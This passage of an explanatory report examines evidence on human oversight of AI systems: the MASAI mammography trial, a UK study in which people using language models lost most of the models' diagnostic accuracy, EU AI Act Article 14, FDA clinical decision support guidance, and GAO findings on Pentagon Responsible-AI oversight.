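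The comparison with two radiologists limits where the result applies. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading for the software to save. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, whose headline reverses the finding on interval cancers. The trial took more than three years from the last enrolment to publication, partly because interval cancers take two years to appear. A developer may replace its software several times in that period.

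### An accurate model that brought no benefit

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what condition the patient might have and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

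The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Many people left out details the model needed, and some got a correct suggestion but didn't use it.

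The participants were members of the public reading about imaginary illnesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how doctors would do. The models were also much weaker than current ones. But most of the accuracy disappeared in the exchange between person and model, and a better model would not necessarily prevent that. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulations did not predict how real people would fail. This supports the doubts about formal proofs that rely on a model of the user.

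A likely reason for the contrast with MASAI is that the software in the Swedish trial received every mammogram in full, without depending on anyone to describe it. The radiologists were also specialists who could examine the same image themselves. The people in the British experiment had to choose what to tell the model and then judge an answer they had little means of checking.

### What authorities ask for

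None of the main official texts in Europe and the United States sets a minimum share of errors that people must catch, but some come closer than others to calling for evidence of the share they do catch.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These requirements go beyond having a person present, but they mainly list abilities, and the article prescribes no test of whether overseers succeed. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight works, especially if it followed Gaube and colleagues in judging oversight by the harm it prevents.

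When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation may add little if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

The article was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

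US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains them. The fourth is that the developer intends the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. The statutory wording covers the developer's intent and doesn't mention measuring how often professionals catch errors.

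The agency recognises that a clinician may have no time for such a review. Under its guidance, software that predicts future heart and circulation problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can escape enforcement of the device rules, but the same software remains under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency will also weigh time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert seems likely to count as time-critical, though the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not explained when a decision does.

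Users need information to review a model's output. CITI Program, a training provider, reports that the agency recommends disclosing the model's known limitations, the results of clinical validation, and any missing or unusual inputs in the current case. A doctor who learns that a blood count is missing has a reason to order one. A planted-error test can show whether she would do so under pressure.

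The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 comes closest to asking for joint evidence. Its summary tells military test teams that testing human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" will be critical. Testing calibration means finding out whether people rely on the system more when it is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. The guidebook also calls for involving testers early and writing requirements that a practical test programme can evaluate. For example, "Operators reject at least 80% of planted misidentifications within two minutes" would be much easier to test than "The operator remains in control". But the guidebook is guidance for test teams, and a programme's managers still have to fund the test and act on the result.

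Some military projects have struggled with more basic steps. *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is based on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, and a 2022 plan divides the work into 64 efforts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memorandum does not have the status of a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

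The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. The answers date from the summer of 2025, some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO warns that ten cases can't represent a department that had reported 378 by February 2026. Still, monitoring outputs is easier than measuring how people respond to them, so a project without plans to monitor outputs is unlikely to be measuring people's responses.

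The office responsible for the policy had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but neither step would by itself require anyone to test whether operators catch errors. The department's January 2026 AI strategy does call for metrics of how new AI capabilities affect the mission, and commanders could include the share of wrong recommendations that their staff stop.
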